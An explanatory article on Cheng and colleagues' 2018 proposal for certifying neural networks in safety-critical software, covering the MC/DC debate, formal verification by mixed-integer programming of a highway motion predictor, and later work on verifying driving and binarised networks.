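# "Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications" (Cheng et al., DATE 2018): its certification proposal, its highway experiment and the research that followed

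## What did the paper say a certification case for a neural network needs?

*Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* is a two-page research paper about how engineers could certify software that contains a neural network. It proposes three additions to existing certification practice and applies them to a network that predicts motion on a highway, but it reports detailed results for only one of them, formal verification. Chih-Hong Cheng and seven colleagues, among them Frederik Diehl, Georg Nührenberg, Harald Ruess and Michael Truong-Le, wrote the paper while working at fortiss, a research institute of the state of Bavaria in Munich. They posted it online in September 2017 and presented it at the Design, Automation and Test in Europe conference (DATE) in Dresden in March 2018.

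Software is safety-critical when its failure could kill people or do serious damage, as in flight controls or insulin pumps. Before such software goes into service, its developer has to convince an authority or an assessor that it is safe enough. The certification case is the organised argument and evidence for that conclusion. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, requires a document of this kind, called a "safety case". Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, summarise the safety case as an argument that the safety requirements are complete and are satisfied by evidence from the development work.

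Much of that evidence concerns how people built the software. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues explain in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (2001), a NASA guide to testing airborne software, that the statistics a manufacturer uses to estimate how often a bolt will break do not apply to programs. Standards therefore prescribe a process. Developers write a specification of what the system must and must not do, build the system, and check at each stage that it matches the specification. The checks are stricter when a failure could do more harm. DO-178B, the aviation document on which the NASA guide is based, grades software by level, and level A is the most critical.

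A neural network consists of simple computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network reproduces a large set of examples well enough. The most common activation function, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a ReLU neuron is either on or off for any given input. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang et al., 2018) gives a toy network whose first hidden layer has three neurons. For the input (0, 1), the three sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the outputs are 1, 0 and 1, and the layer's activation pattern is "on, off, on".

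### Understandability, correctness and validity

Existing standards made little provision for such a component. Zhang and Li point out that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, does not recommend AI techniques, and conclude that nobody could use it to verify a neural network. Cheng and colleagues went back to the intentions behind the standards. They wrote that certification has to ensure that the specification is right and that the implementation satisfies it. Confidence in the implementation comes partly from understanding it and partly from checking its behaviour. Their summary table accordingly has a row each for understandability, correctness and validity.

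The row on understandability starts from traceability. In classical practice, a developer links each requirement to the code that implements it, so that an auditor can find out why any line is there. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its code is a short series of multiplications and additions that looks much the same whether the network steers a car or sorts photographs. Whatever is specific to the task is in the weights, which no engineer chose. As a substitute, the paper proposes neuron-to-feature traceability, which means finding the input condition under which an individual neuron activates. In a highway network, for example, a neuron might activate only when there is a car close by on the left.

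A link from a neuron to a feature is weaker than a link from a requirement to code, which exists because somebody wrote the code to meet that requirement. The neuron's link is found by inspecting the finished network, and it shows which input condition the neuron responds to, but not what requirement the neuron serves, or whether it serves any. It could still expose problems, such as a neuron that responds to something irrelevant. Cheng and colleagues hope only for "confidence regarding the meaning" of a network, and they concede that in their own study the available techniques made the network only partly understandable. Zhang and Li, who reviewed 83 papers from 2011 to 2018, also called better interpretability crucial for industrial use.

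To show that a program is correct, classical practice relies on extensive testing, with a coverage criterion to measure how much of the program the tests have exercised. The paper proposes dropping coverage criteria such as MC/DC (modified condition/decision coverage), the only removal marked in its table, and adding formal analysis. This means proving mathematically that a safety property holds for every input in a stated range, including inputs that were never tested. In the highway experiment, the property was that the predictor never suggests a large leftward velocity while another vehicle is on the left, and some of the networks failed to guarantee it.

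"Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications" proposes that certification should deliver "best effort" claims against a classical specification, which it describes as partially incomplete. A proof needs a property stated mathematically. Engineers can state a rule about keeping out of an occupied lane this way, but nobody has a formula for driving sensibly, so the network learns that part of the desired behaviour from examples.

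The row on validity concerns whether developers are building the right system. They usually check this through prototypes, design reviews and acceptance tests, and reviewers need a specification they can read. For a network, the specification is a mixture of written rules and training data, and the knowledge in the data is implicit. A recording of a driver cutting in front of a truck, for example, serves as an instruction to do the same. Cheng and colleagues therefore want developers to validate the data as a new type of specification, for instance by guaranteeing that the training set contains no risky driving. Developers must define "risky" before they can filter for it, so validating the data depends on having good written rules.

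### The argument against MC/DC

Of the three changes, the removal of MC/DC has the most definite argument behind it, and the argument is partly wrong.

MC/DC measures how thoroughly a set of tests exercises the choices in a program. In its vocabulary a decision is a true-or-false expression, and the conditions are the simplest parts of it, the ones that contain no "and", "or" or "not". Sun and colleagues use this decision as an example:

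((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4)

The decision has three conditions and so eight combinations of true and false, but four tests are enough for MC/DC. In the first test, the first two conditions are false and the third is true, which makes the decision false. The second test changes only the first condition to true, and the decision becomes true. The third test goes back to the starting values and changes only the second condition to true, which also makes the decision true. The fourth test keeps those values but changes the third condition to false, which makes the decision false again. Each condition has then changed the outcome on its own.

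Cheng and colleagues argue that MC/DC is either trivial or almost impossible to satisfy for a neural network, depending on the activation function. An arctangent neuron computes a smooth formula with no if-then-else, so one test satisfies MC/DC for a whole network of them. A ReLU neuron contains an if-then-else, and they call MC/DC "intractable" for ReLU networks because the number of possible branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

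The number of combinations does grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Forty ReLU neurons, as many as in the smallest network of the highway experiment, have up to 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) on/off combinations, though the weights may make some of them impossible. At a hundred tests a second, testing all 2^40 once would take about 350 years.

But MC/DC does not require all the combinations. Under the DO-178B definition, which Hayhurst and colleagues reproduce, every condition and every decision must take both outcomes at least once, and the tests must show that each condition can affect its decision independently. Multiple condition coverage does require every combination, which means 2^n tests for a decision with n inputs, while MC/DC generally needs a minimum of n + 1. Its inventors wanted most of the benefit of exhaustive testing with only linear growth in the number of tests, because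 real avionics code contains expressions with more than 36 conditions. The distinction is still standard. *An Efficient Algorithm for Generating Minimal Unique-Cause MC/DC Test Cases* (2025) also attributes the exponential figure to multiple condition coverage and presents MC/DC as the practical compromise.

A ReLU is about the easiest case for MC/DC because its decision, whether the sum is positive, has a single condition. Hayhurst and colleagues count two tests for an if-then-else of that kind. Forty neurons therefore have 80 outcomes to cover. The first test covers one outcome for each neuron, and in the worst case each of the 40 opposite outcomes needs a separate test, so the suite needs at least 2 tests and at most 41, provided that every neuron can switch both ways. That number is small, though finding an input that flips a particular neuron deep in the network may take a serious search.

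Cheng and colleagues' claim would hold for a stricter criterion, which Sun and colleagues call safety coverage. It requires a test for every pattern of ReLU activations. Sun and colleagues compare it to covering every possible path through a program and cite a proof that full coverage is NP-hard, meaning that no known method achieves it efficiently in general. The exponential number of patterns also affects Cheng and colleagues' remedy, which is to replace tests with proofs. A proof about all inputs has to exclude violations under every reachable pattern, although a good solver can discard many patterns at once. The difficulty moves to the solver, and Cheng and colleagues list the scalability of verification among the problems still to solve.

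Dropping MC/DC may still be right, for a different reason. If somewhere between 2 and 41 tests satisfy the criterion on a forty-neuron network, full coverage is weak evidence of thorough testing. Sun and colleagues make this objection to neuron coverage, a simpler measure that requires each neuron to switch on at least once, because a few inputs from the training set can bring it to 100 percent.

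In DO-178B, engineers derive tests from the requirements and then measure coverage to find code the tests never reached, since that code may do something the requirements don't call for. But in an ordinary neural network, nearly all the code runs on every input. Unintended behaviour comes from the weights, and the branch that checks whether a sum is positive is the same in a safe network as in a dangerous one.

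Deleting the coverage criterion creates a problem that the two pages don't mention. Hayhurst and colleagues describe coverage as an exit criterion, a way to decide when there has been enough testing. A proof makes that decision unnecessary for rules that engineers have written down. But behaviour specified only by the data still has to be tested, and without the coverage criterion the table gives developers no way to decide when to stop.

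Sun and colleagues tried to repair the criterion instead, publishing four versions of MC/DC for networks in March 2018, the month of the DATE conference. The version closest to the original treats a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the preceding layer as its conditions. Two inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if changing from one input to the other switches both neurons but leaves every other neuron in the earlier layer on or off as it was. Four hidden layers of ten neurons contain 300 such pairs, which is a manageable number, and covering them all is far more demanding than running 41 tests of single branches.

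The analogy with MC/DC is loose, though. Strict MC/DC holds the other conditions fixed, whereas here only their on/off state has to stay the same and their values may change. In Sun and colleagues' worked example, the earlier neuron drops from 0.4 to off, and the sum in the later neuron falls from 0.8 to −14. Nearly all of that fall comes from a neighbour whose output rises from 0 to 2 and reaches the later neuron with a weight of −7. Switching off the earlier neuron alone would have brought the sum to exactly zero, which Sun and colleagues still count as on. The pair therefore counts as covered even though the example does not show that the earlier neuron has an independent effect.

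The method was good at finding faults. The team generated tests for ten small networks that read handwritten digits, each at least 97 percent accurate. The tests covered between 86.7 and 100 percent of the neuron pairs, and between 5.8 and 18.9 percent of the test pairs were adversarial examples, inputs that differ very slightly but receive different labels. The value of the coverage figure in a certification case is less clear, because in the two networks that reached 100 percent coverage, 9.4 and 12.0 percent of the test pairs were adversarial. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) nevertheless predicts that measures of this family are more likely than others to enter certification, because they resemble what software engineers already use.

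### The three additions in current aviation guidance

MC/DC came out of aviation, and European aviation authorities and standards bodies are now drafting rules for the same problem, none of them final. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had yet to publish its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Until then, the most detailed guidance is EASA's concept paper on AI, whose third issue appeared in draft in June 2026.

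Of the paper's proposed additions, data validation has fared best. In a briefing for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the quality and representativeness of the result. It gives a similar reason to Cheng and colleagues, that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. But Cheng and colleagues emphasise keeping bad examples out, while EASA emphasises representing the conditions of use. These aims can conflict, because a training set without any risky driving is less representative of a real highway.

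Formal analysis is welcome but optional. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, a study from the German Aerospace Center, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) summarise the concept paper's requirements as verification against a formal specification, evidence of stable and robust behaviour across all intended operating conditions, and quantified bounds on generalisation, which is how well the model performs on inputs outside its training data. They add that no finite set of tests can establish correctness over a large input space, which was also the idea behind the 2017 proposal.

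Developers may choose their own tools and methods, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) confirms that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which to use. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint report by EASA and Collins Aerospace on formal methods, finds that these methods apply to several key objectives of the concept paper but recommends no particular one. The demand for generalisation bounds has no counterpart in the 2017 table, which pairs proofs about written rules with checks on data but doesn't cover whether the network learned the right thing from the data.

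Christensen and colleagues' own solution depends on a fully explicit specification, the large table of collision-avoidance advice that their networks compress. The researchers can compare every entry with the network's answer and separately store the entries it gets wrong. The highway predictor has no such table.

EASA's framework has no direct equivalent of neuron-to-feature traceability. EASA does ask for explainability, by which it means information that lets users and authorities understand a system's function, limits and outputs at a level of detail that suits the situation. A developer could presumably provide this information without explaining what individual neurons do.

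The other document in preparation is ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the European half of the committee, still lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee started from the same complaint as Cheng and colleagues. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, lists as one of the gaps in current certification that the low-level design a machine develops is not directly traceable to functional needs.

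The committee mostly responds by restricting what the standard covers. Developers must train the model on labelled examples before deployment, and the model may not keep learning in service. System-level requirements then govern performance and data quality. The standard also excludes any function above assurance level C. DO-178B requires MC/DC only at level A. At level C it requires only statement coverage, which means running every statement at least once, and almost any single input achieves this on a simple network. The first issue of the standard therefore does not cover the software that would need a replacement for MC/DC.

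## What did the highway experiment test, and what did it find?

Cheng and colleagues tried out their proposal on a motion predictor, a network that predicts a car's next action from a description of the traffic around it. The predictor's design came from *Deep neural networks for Markovian interactive scene prediction in highway scenarios* by Lenz, Diehl and colleagues (2017). Frederik Diehl and Michael Truong-Le worked on both papers.

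### The predictor and the safety rule

The network has 84 inputs, which describe the car's own speed profile, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the condition of the road. It outputs a probability distribution over the car's next action, which consists of a lateral velocity (how fast the car moves sideways) and a longitudinal acceleration (how hard it speeds up or brakes).

*Graph Neural Networks for Modelling Traffic Participant Interaction* (Diehl, Brunner and colleagues, 2019) describes the predictor as a fast model for Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible sequences of actions and spends most of its time on the promising ones. According to *Learning Interaction-Aware Probabilistic Driver Behavior Models from Urban Scenarios* (Schulz, Hubmann and colleagues), such planners may call a driver model thousands of times per time step, so the model has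 to be simple. A simple model also suited the experiment because small networks are easier to verify. This simplicity apparently didn't reduce accuracy much. Schulz and colleagues report that in the original comparison a plain feed-forward network, which passes information once from input to output, beat recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier time steps.

The distribution is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves. A driver who comes up behind a slow truck may brake or pull out, and a single bell curve fitted to both options could peak at drifting halfway into the next lane. A mixture can give each option its own curve. For a single quantity a, such as acceleration, *Graph Convolution Networks for Probabilistic Modeling of Driving Acceleration* (2019) gives the formula

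p(a) = w₁ N(a | μ₁, σ₁²) + … + w_K N(a | μ_K, σ_K²)

The network outputs a mean μ, a standard deviation σ and a weight w for each of the K curves. The weights add up to 1.

Cheng and colleagues made the safety rule precise by requiring the mean suggested leftward velocity to stay below a threshold whenever a vehicle is on the car's left.

The mean is a weak summary of a mixture, though. Suppose the left lane is occupied, and the network gives a weight of 90 percent to staying in lane, at 0 m/s, and 10 percent to swerving left at 4 m/s. The mean is only 0.4 m/s, which is lower than the best result in the experiment. A limit on the mean of each curve would catch this case. Cheng and colleagues don't say which mean they bounded, but it may have been each curve's mean, because their method requires linear expressions. Each curve's mean is a direct output of the network, while calculating the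 overall mean involves multiplying outputs together.

### Turning a network into constraints

The verification method comes from a companion paper, *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, in which Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) calculated how much input disturbance a classifier can tolerate. They translated the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The highway experiment uses the same translation to find the largest leftward velocity the network can output while a vehicle is on the left.

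Part of a network is linear already. The sum inside a neuron is

im = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant w₀. The difficulty is the ReLU, which has a bend at zero. The companion paper deals with it by the "big-M" method. Each neuron gets a variable b, which must be 0 or 1, and a constant M, which is at least as large as any value the sum can reach in either direction. Six constraints then tie the neuron's output y to its sum:

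- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ im
- im − bM ≤ 0
- im + (1 − b)M ≥ 0
- y ≤ im + (1 − b)M
- y ≤ bM

If a neuron has one input x between 0 and 1 and computes the sum im = 2x − 1, that sum lies between −1 and 1, so M = 1 is large enough.

If b = 0, the constraint y ≤ bM becomes y ≤ 0, which together with y ≥ 0 forces the output to be 0. The constraint im − bM ≤ 0 becomes im ≤ 0, so b can be 0 only when x is at most 0.5. If b = 1, the constraint y ≤ im + (1 − b)M becomes y ≤ im, which together with y ≥ im forces the output to equal the sum. The constraint im + (1 − b)M ≥ 0 becomes im ≥ 0, so b can be 1 only when x is at least 0.5. The variable b therefore records whether the neuron is on. At exactly x = 0.5, b can take either value, and the output is 0 in both cases.

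The program for a whole network has one such group of constraints per neuron, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. Another constraint puts a vehicle on the left, and a solver then maximises the lateral velocity. If the solver finishes, its answer is the exact maximum over every input in the permitted ranges.

A solver can usually avoid trying every combination of switches by using branch and bound. It first lets the switches take fractional values such as 0.5. This makes the problem easy to solve but allows results the network can't produce, so the maximum it finds is at least as high as the true one. The solver then picks a switch, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and calculates a new maximum for each branch. If a branch's maximum is no higher than a velocity already found to be possible, the solver discards that branch and all the combinations in it.

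The method works well only if M is small. In the example neuron, the true output at x = 0.5 is 0. With b = 0.5 and M = 1, the constraints permit any output up to 0.5. With M = 10,000, which Cheng and colleagues used as a naive baseline in the companion paper, the constraints permit any output up to 5,000, so a solver can rule out very little.

Cheng and colleagues therefore calculate M from the ranges of the inputs, working through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, they set every weighted input to its smallest possible value to get a lower limit on the sum, then to its largest to get an upper limit. In the example, 2x lies between 0 and 2, so the sum lies between −1 and 1. The calculation can also remove switches. If x had to be between 0.6 and 1, the sum would lie between 0.2 and 1 and the neuron would always be on. The single equation y = im could then replace all six constraints,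 and b would no longer be needed.

They tightened the ranges further by solving small MILPs that span neighbouring layers, and they made the solver branch on the earliest layers first. On digit-recognition networks with 200 hidden neurons, these two measures let the solver settle several problems in one to two minutes that otherwise timed out after an hour. The measures slowed down some easy problems, in one case from 0.3 seconds to 328.3 seconds. All of these problems concerned small changes to a single image, which the companion paper describes as a much simpler task than searching over all inputs.

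The encoding was also looser than necessary. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that it uses the same M for both the negative and positive limits on a neuron's sum. If the sum lies between −1 and 9, M has to be 9, and at a sum of 0 the fractional switch allows an output of up to 4.5. Using −1 and 9 as separate limits lowers this to 0.9. When they used the single M in their own verifier, the average solving time for one digit-reading network rose from 0.08 to 133 seconds.

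### The results

Cheng and colleagues trained networks of six sizes on the same data and verified them on a 12-core Google virtual machine. A 4×10 network has four hidden layers of ten neurons each.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Maximum leftward velocity with a vehicle on the left (m/s) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10 | 40 | 0.688 | 5.4 |
| 4×20 | 80 | 0.467 | 549.1 |
| 4×25 | 100 | 2.109 | 28.2 |
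| 4×40 | 160 | 1.959 | 645.9 |
| 4×50 | 200 | 1.728 | 13,351.2 |
| 4×60 | 240 | not found | time-out |
| 4×60 | 240 | proof that it never exceeds 3 | 11,059.8 |

A car moving sideways at 0.467 m/s takes about 7.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre-wide lane, while one moving at 2.109 m/s takes about 1.7 seconds.

The most important result is that networks trained on the same data differed greatly in safety. Cheng and colleagues call it surprising that some of them could not guarantee the rule. They write that they had checked the training data beforehand and found no examples of the dangerous behaviour, but a few of the networks produced it anyway. Removing bad examples evidently doesn't stop a network from behaving badly in situations that the remaining examples don't cover. The differences between the networks also mean that a proof for one is no evidence about another, so a developer who retrains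 a network has to verify it again.

The reason the networks differed is less clear. There was only one network of each size, so the cause could be the size or the random starting point of the training. The two smallest networks have the lowest maxima, but from 4×25 upwards the maximum falls as the networks grow. The paper also doesn't report how accurately any of the networks predicted traffic. A network that always predicted a lateral velocity of zero would pass the safety test perfectly but be useless. The 4×20 network may have learned the rule best, or it may have predicted few lane changes of any kind.

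Verification took about 2,500 times as long for the 200-neuron network as for the 40-neuron network, but larger networks didn't always take longer. The solver finished the 4×25 network 19 times faster than the 4×20 network, even though the 4×25 network has 20 more neurons.

Tjeng and colleagues offer a likely explanation. They found that solving time depends less on the total number of neurons than on how many the range calculation leaves undecided, because each undecided neuron needs a switch. Two of their networks had the same architecture, with 4,804 ReLUs each. One averaged about 121 undecided neurons and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other averaged about 546 and took 136 seconds. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many neurons were undecided in the highway networks, but it was probably a large share, because the rule covers every traffic situation with a vehicle on the left,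 so the input ranges start out wide.

For the 4×60 network, the solver failed to find the maximum velocity but did prove that the velocity never exceeds 3 m/s, which is easier. Suppose the true maximum is 1.9 m/s and the solver's upper bound for one branch is 2.5 m/s. The solver must keep splitting that branch to find the exact maximum, but it can discard the branch immediately if it only has to prove the 3 m/s limit.

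The proof still took more than three hours. The paper doesn't state the time limit, but the solver ran for 13,351.2 seconds on the 4×50 network, so unless the limit varied, the proof took less time than the search that timed out. A solver that stops early normally has an upper bound on the velocity and the highest velocity found so far, but the table gives neither for the search that timed out.

A proof of this kind is enough for certification if engineers can justify the limit. A looser limit is usually easier to prove, so a developer could be tempted to choose a limit because the solver can prove it.

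### The missing threshold, inputs and data

Cheng and colleagues never give the threshold that some networks failed. It can't have been 3 m/s, because every maximum in the table is lower than that and a proof shows that the 4×60 network never exceeds it. With a threshold of 2 m/s, only the 4×25 network would fail. With 1 m/s, the 4×40 and 4×50 networks would fail as well, and the 4×60 network would be undecided.

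The paper also doesn't give the permitted ranges of the 84 inputs or define a vehicle "on the left", such as how close it has to be. The maxima depend on both. If the ranges are too narrow, the proof doesn't cover real traffic. If they are wide and each input varies independently, a good network could fail because the maximum may occur in an impossible situation, such as a speed profile that jumps from 0 to 40 m/s in an instant. The solver finds the input that produces each maximum, so printing those inputs would have shown whether the failures were realistic.

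The paper describes the validation of the training data in half a sentence. It doesn't describe the data set, how the team searched it, or how many examples they removed, if any. The paper is just as brief about understanding individual neurons. It names one technique, deconvolution, which traces a neuron's activation back to the input pattern that caused it, but gives no figures for how well the technique worked.

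The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the lane change. The experiment concerns a vehicle on the left, but the abstract describes a guarantee against moving right when a vehicle is on the right, and Cheng and colleagues kept that wording in the conference proceedings. The same method would work for either side, but a network may not treat left and right alike, so a guarantee for the right can't be inferred from the figures for the left.

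### From one prediction to a safe car

A motion predictor needs other components to steer a car. *Motion Planning for Highly-Automated Vehicles under Uncertainties and Interactions with Human Drivers* (Lenz, 2018) describes a complete planner for merging into dense traffic. Neural networks model how other drivers will react, and they also guide a tree search towards promising actions for the car itself. A final optimisation step adjusts the chosen trajectory to reduce the probability and severity of a collision.

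In a planner like this, a later stage might correct a dangerous suggestion from the network or produce a dangerous trajectory from a harmless one. The safety rule makes sense for a network that proposes actions for the car, but not for one that predicts what human drivers will do. Some drivers do swerve into occupied lanes, and a network that could never predict this would be a worse model of the traffic.

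A proof about driving has to include how the vehicles move. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) does this for a highway, though only for driving in a straight line. It models the continuous motion of the car and its environment, derives the constraints a controller must obey to stay safe, and checks neural networks against them. For two networks trained in a highway simulator, it exhaustively described their unsafe behaviour. The 3 m/s limit in the earlier experiment was not derived this way. At that speed a car closes a one-metre sideways gap in a third of a second, and the rule doesn't account for the size of the gap.

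## Did formal verification grow to the networks that cars use?

The largest highway network had 240 hidden neurons, whereas a network that reads camera images can have millions. Cheng and colleagues ended their paper by asking for faster verification, and suggested that quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision, might allow it. They also recommended "hints", which means training a network on both examples and rules that engineers already know. Researchers have since made verification much faster but have made less progress on stating rules about camera images, a problem that the highway experiment didn't have.

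### Binarised networks

Binarised networks are the most extreme kind of quantised network, with every weight and signal either +1 or −1. They need little power, which makes them attractive for small embedded devices. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017) developed a way to verify them in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*. They released the paper on 9 October 2017, about a month after the DATE preprint, so the two projects probably ran in parallel.

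Suppose a binarised neuron receives the signals +1, +1, −1, +1, +1 and has the weights −1, +1, −1, −1, +1. The products are −1, +1, +1, −1 and +1, which sum to 1, and the neuron outputs +1 because this isn't negative. A product is +1 exactly when the signal matches the weight, so a simpler way to get the same output is to count the matches, here three of five, and check whether they make up at least half of the inputs.

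Logic gates can do this, so the team turned the whole network into a digital circuit. They added a second circuit that outputs 1 if the network does something forbidden, such as giving one image high scores as both a stop sign and a priority-road sign. Existing tools for checking chip designs then translate the combined circuit into a logical formula, and a satisfiability solver searches for an input that makes the formula true. Any such input triggers the forbidden behaviour. If the solver shows that none exists, the network obeys the rule for every possible input.

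In the worst case this is no easier than verifying a ReLU network, and the direct translation of the largest networks ran out of memory on a machine with 250 gigabytes. To address this, the team shared counts between neurons. All the neurons in a layer receive the same signals, and since there are only two possible weights, many neurons have identical weights on some of their inputs. If three neurons have the same weights on 40 inputs, the circuit can count the matches among those 40 once instead of three times. Finding the best way to share is itself NP-hard, so the team used a quick search for a good one. Ordinary networks can't benefit from this method because their weights are rarely identical.

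The table shows some of the results. Each question is whether two classes can both reach a given percentage of the maximum score. The time limit was 90 minutes.

| Network | Both scores reach | Answer | Time without sharing | Time with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3×100 | 18% | possible | 2 min 16 s | 54 s |
| Digits, 3×100 | 60% | possible | time-out | 10 min 50 s |
| Digits, 3×100 | 90% | impossible | 2 min 5 s | 1 min 0 s |
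| Traffic signs, 3×500 | 60% | unknown | time-out | time-out |
| Traffic signs, 3×500 | 95% | impossible | 31 min 25 s | 41 min 9 s |
| Traffic signs, 3×1000 | 40% | possible | out of memory | 9 min 35 s |

Sharing halved the time in most cases, though it slowed down one of the two proofs. For the 3×1000 network, the solver found a violation for all four questions, which is often easier than ruling one out. The largest network with a proof therefore had 1,500 hidden neurons, about six times as many as in the highway experiment, but each neuron is far simpler. The proof is also weak, since it rules out two scores of 95 percent, while the solver found an input for which the same network produces two scores of 40 percent.

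### Rules about camera images

A faster solver doesn't help engineers who can't state the rule they want to verify. The highway rule was easy to state because the network's inputs included details of the neighbouring vehicles. A camera image is a list of pixel values, and nobody can write constraints on those values that hold exactly when the road bends to the right.

*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem with a network from Audi that was a standby system. The network reads road images and outputs the next point the car should drive to and the direction it should face. Researchers call this "direct perception" because the network skips the usual step of identifying objects and lane markings.

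The team trained a small second network, the "input property characterizer", to recognize the condition from examples. People label images according to whether the road bends right, and the network learns to predict those labels. It takes as input the values of neurons near the end of Audi's network, which represent high-level features, rather than the image itself.

This arrangement also makes the verification problem much smaller, because the solver can ignore every layer before the one that the characterizer reads. It only has to check whether any combination of values in that layer makes the characterizer output "bends right" while the main network steers far left. If no combination does this, no image can, because every image produces some combination of values in that layer. The remaining layers were simple enough for the MILP method from the highway experiment.

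The solver still needs limits on the values in that layer. If engineers calculate these limits from all possible pixel values, the permitted range includes values from images that no camera would take. Cheng and colleagues write that verification then always produces counterexamples that experts reject, such as images without texture.

They therefore took the limits from the training data. If a neuron's value ranged from −0.1 to 0.6 over all the training images, the solver considered only that range. The proof then holds only for values within the recorded ranges, so a runtime monitor has to warn when a new image produces a value outside them. Separate ranges were often still too loose. If two neurons always rise and fall together between 0 and 1, their ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. In some cases the team excluded such combinations by also recording the largest and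 smallest differences between adjacent neurons.

Using data from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, which seems a likelier mistake. They suspected a flaw in the network, but such a proof can also fail because of a combination of neuron values that no real image produces, even though it lies within the recorded ranges.

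They couldn't even pose the question from the highway experiment, because the characterizer they trained to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. They suggest that a network discards information it doesn't need for its output, so there may be nothing left to detect in the last layers. That would also be a safety problem, because a network whose last layers contain no trace of a neighbouring car can't take that car into account, and another component has to keep the vehicle out of an occupied lane.

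Even a successful proof is weaker here than in the highway experiment, because the characterizer can be wrong. If it misses a right-hand bend, the proof leaves out a case it should cover, whereas if it mistakes a straight road for a right-hand bend, the proof only covers a harmless extra case. Cheng and colleagues call the probability of a miss γ and claim a statistical guarantee of 1 − γ, provided that the network behaves safely on all the training images that the characterizer misses.

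That figure can overstate the network's safety, because γ is a share of all images. If 20 percent of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses one in twenty of them, γ is 1 percent and the guarantee is 99 percent, although the proof leaves out 5 percent of the bend images. The figure is almost meaningless for rare conditions. If one image in a thousand shows a child on the road, a characterizer that never detects a child has a γ of only 0.1 percent. The solver will find no violation, because no input counts as showing a child. Only the check on the training images can then prevent a 99.9 percent guarantee.

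### Training with known rules

Besides using verification to reject bad networks, developers might use hints to help produce good ones. Clean training data was not enough in the highway experiment. With a hint, the training algorithm could also make up situations with a vehicle on the left and penalise any large leftward velocity, without needing a recording of what a human driver did.

In Cheng's work on direct perception, the closest thing to this is a training method from *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving* (Cheng, 2019), which dates from the same year as the Audi study. The method allows for imprecise labels. When people marked the centre of a lane twice on the same 1,280-pixel-wide image, the two marks were often 10 pixels apart. The method therefore treats any prediction within a tolerance Δ of the label as correct.

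It then disturbs the features in a late layer by up to κ, calculates limits on the resulting outputs, and penalises whatever lies outside the tolerance. If the tolerance runs from −1 to 4 and the calculated outputs run from −2 to 5.5, the overshoot is 1 at the bottom and 1.5 at the top, and the error is half the total, 1.25. If training brings the error to zero for an image, any new image whose features are within κ of that image's features is guaranteed an output within Δ of that image's label. Cheng notes that in practice the overall error never gets close to zero. In a test on six lane-finding networks, the extra training made some much harder to mislead with small changes to the image but had little effect on others.

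The method teaches a network that similar inputs should have similar outputs. This is desirable in almost any network and involves no rule about driving, so it isn't really a hint in the sense of the 2017 proposal. Cheng also cites neither the proposal nor Yaser Abu-Mostafa's 1995 paper on hints, from which the proposal took the idea. The ideas are similar, but there is no sign that this work grew out of the closing remarks.

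Other researchers have trained networks to pass verification, which can make them much less accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes several such networks that sort small colour photographs into ten classes. One network, trained to withstand changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel, labelled 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and a verifier could prove robustness for 66.0 percent. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent.

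The competition also included a set of networks closer to hints, built for control tasks and required to satisfy safety properties in every state of the system. Their developers supplied twelve networks, six originals and a fine-tuned version of each. The best tools proved the properties for six networks and refuted them for the other six, as one would expect if fine-tuning had repaired all six originals.

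### What current tools can prove

Researchers have compared their verification tools at VNN-COMP, an annual competition, since 2020. Eight teams entered the 2025 round, described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026. α,β-CROWN won in 2026, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main part of the competition. It had also won every round from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues).

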